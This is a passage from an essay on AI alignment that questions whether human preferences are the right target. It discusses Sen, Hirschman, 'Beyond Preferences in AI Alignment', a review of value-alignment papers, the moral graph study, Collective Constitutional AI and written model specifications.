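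*Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2017) draws the broader point from Sen's work that satisfying the preference a choice reveals need not make the person better off. Raters who follow a company's instructions are similar to the prisoners, because their choices may reveal a rule they have agreed to apply.

Sen later used the example, included in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, of a polite guest who takes an apple when there are two in the basket but takes nothing when only one is left. The choices alone look inconsistent, but they make sense once we know that the guest thinks it rude to take the last apple. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. A developer who deletes conflicting labels as errors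 is therefore assuming something about what the raters were trying to do.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Against Parsimony* (1984) that people also have preferences about their preferences. The writer may click on praise but wish she wanted criticism. Hirschman used this to separate tastes from values. People don't usually argue about tastes, such as liking apples more than pears, but a preference that a person argues about, even with themselves, is turning into a value. Lambert takes Hirschman's point to mean that preferences may be unmeasurable. That seems too strong, because although a click alone doesn't show whether the writer is happy with her choice, a developer could ask her.

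### Values that don't fit on one scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case against treating preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that some values are incommensurable, meaning a person has no common scale for weighing them. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. This violates completeness, the assumption that a person always either prefers one of two options or finds them equally good. Li cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

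Their second objection is that a preference leaves out the reasons for it. Suppose two raters both prefer an answer that corrects a user's mistake, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. They will disagree when the honest answer is the longer one. A system that learned only their original choice can't predict that disagreement.

A developer could respond by scoring honesty and brevity separately and giving each a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that many evaluative concepts are too complex to treat as simple features of an answer. To judge whether advice was helpful, for instance, someone has to work out what the person was trying to do and whether the advice contributed to it. This is a good objection to short lists of features, but a weaker one to using a large neural network, which might learn to make such judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language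 models may capture much of what these concepts mean.

They also warn against mixing up different kinds of preference. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers measures how much users would enjoy the model, but whether the company should offer it also depends on what the company owes the copyright holders. One of their suggestions is to give copyright holders a veto. For judgements of harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people who would be most affected.

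They propose instead to align each system with standards that suit its social role, and say everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. A good general-purpose assistant would admit uncertainty about what a user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm other people. It would also recognise that a user's values can matter more than an immediate request. In the short story example, the assistant might explain the problem with the ending and let the writer decide whether to change it.

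### What alignment researchers mean by values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment to see how researchers use the word "value". They answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, and at least two team members read each one.

| Finding | Share of papers | Agreement between readers | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
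| Neither defines nor describes values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Doesn't say which group's values to follow | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |

Only 9% of the papers based values on principles. The readers agreed less on subtler questions, such as whether a paper described values in their social context (53% agreement). Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at about 85%, but the average over the fifteen questions they list is 70%. Low κ values occur partly because most papers got the same answer, which raises the agreement expected by chance.

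The 82% and 87% also partly reflect how Smart and colleagues found the papers. They started from four influential papers, including Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments and OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and looked for work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Papers that cite the main work on RLHF will tend to use preferences and rewards. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising for this reason.

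The 79% is more informative because RLHF doesn't prevent researchers from defining what a value is. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a separate review of 172 papers, similarly found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow and sometimes missing.

### How defenders can reply

Some researchers deliberately leave values undefined. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper that describes its approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people supply enough feedback, and a 2023 paper that assumes researchers can avoid catastrophe without first settling philosophical questions about human values. This assumption is plausible if the aim is to stop a system from doing something nearly everyone would reject, but it is less helpful when a chatbot has to advise someone about an abortion.

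A defender of using a single reward can accept that some values are incommensurable, because a rater may be able to rank the answers even when the user can't rank the options. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may be unable to rank the two countries, but a rater can still prefer an answer that sets out the considerations to one that tells the person to leave. This defence fails when the conflict is between the answers themselves, such as when one is kinder and the other more frank.

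Another reply is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. This handles many mistakes, and one practical version is to show raters the consequences of a purchase before they judge the advice. But it gives up some of the advantages of using preferences, because the developer has to estimate what people would want and decide which facts are relevant.

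Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution, because people's values can change without their becoming better informed. If the writer takes up poetry and comes to care more about sound than about honesty, she hasn't corrected an error. A chatbot that assists her for years would need some other basis for deciding which of her preferences to serve, and it might also have caused the change.

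The most defensible reply is that preferences are imperfect evidence of values, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree. They say that raters in RLHF already judge whether answers meet standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a model can learn those standards from their choices. On this view, a developer can keep collecting comparisons but should treat them as evidence. If most raters fail to notice a kind of discrimination, for example, the developer can overrule them or ask people who know more about it. That would be hard to justify if the aim were only to satisfy the raters' preferences.

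### Interviews about what matters

Developers can also ask people about their values directly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 Americans who were representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

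Each participant chose one of three requests that a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, or one from a user asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider when responding. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask about their own past choices and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. On abortion, one card might be about helping the girl make her own decision, and another about helping her find someone with more life experience to talk to. The researchers report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

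GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three stories each and said whether the person had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the leading value for each situation, they used PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. If people judge value A wiser than B, and value D wiser than A, then D also benefits from the support for A, which a simple count of votes for D would miss.

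The researchers did not train a model on the graph. They propose looking up the leading value for the situation in each prompt, then having raters or a language model score how well each answer follows it, using the card much like a rubric. They also suggest training a reward model to prefer answers based on wiser values.

The study mostly measured how participants felt about the process. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. These are encouraging results on divisive questions, but people can approve of a process without approving of how a model trained on its output behaves.

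The researchers also looked for signs that the graph reflects expertise. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value they expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly in a ranking by vote count. About 13 people expressed it (22% of those conversations), so this is a single case based on a small group.

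The agreement about wisdom is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing a second group the same two values in the opposite order would help separate the story's effect from the participants' own judgement.

The method still relies on preferences at two points. Judging which of two values is wiser is itself a pairwise comparison, although people compare reasons instead of answers. Someone must then judge which answers fit the leading value. The method also has no solution when the judgements form a circle, such as when A is judged wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. For such cases, the researchers suggest personalised models or a vote.

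### Public votes on principles

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a chatbot's principles. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The platform can identify statements supported by groups that otherwise disagree.

The principles reach training through constitutional AI, in which a language model reads a principle and two answers and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choices serve as preference data. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on principles written by Anthropic. The first showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.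 Unlike the moral graph study, this one tested a trained model, but lower bias doesn't show that the model reflects what the participants meant.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that the statements are often too vague to guide a model. Their examples include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can vote for the second while disagreeing about what the right thing is in almost every case. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises with comparable samples, and participants in their moral graph study gave more favourable answers to every relevant survey question. But they had designed the moral graph method themselves, and the surveys covered the process rather than the behaviour of any model.

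The votes are stated preferences about principles, so the process doesn't avoid preferences either. It also leaves much of the interpretation to the language model that compares the answers. For example, that model has to interpret "fun" in a conversation about a funeral, and human feedback may have shaped how it does so. In Anthropic's original version of constitutional AI, the language model supplied the comparisons for harmlessness, but people still supplied those for helpfulness.

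### Specifications written by companies

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, first published in 2024, sets out general objectives, specific rules and default behaviour for cases the rules don't settle. A company can revise such a document more easily than a large set of labels, and outsiders can criticise it. However, its authority comes from the company, so developers who use one can no longer claim to be keeping their own ideals out of the model.

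Developers can use a specification in training as instructions for raters or as a standard that a language model uses to judge answers. OpenAI said in 2024 that it intended to use its specification to guide researchers and raters. Outsiders can test whether the model's answers comply with the published text, but they normally can't see the raters' labels, so they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the wording, the labels or the training.

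Raters' preferences still matter wherever a written specification leaves room for judgement. If a specification tells a model to be honest and kind, a rater comparing two comments on a writer's story must decide how much bluntness is too much. OpenAI also used preferences to check its own specification. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to rank answers to contentious prompts, compared their rankings with what the specification implied, and revised some passages where the two differed.
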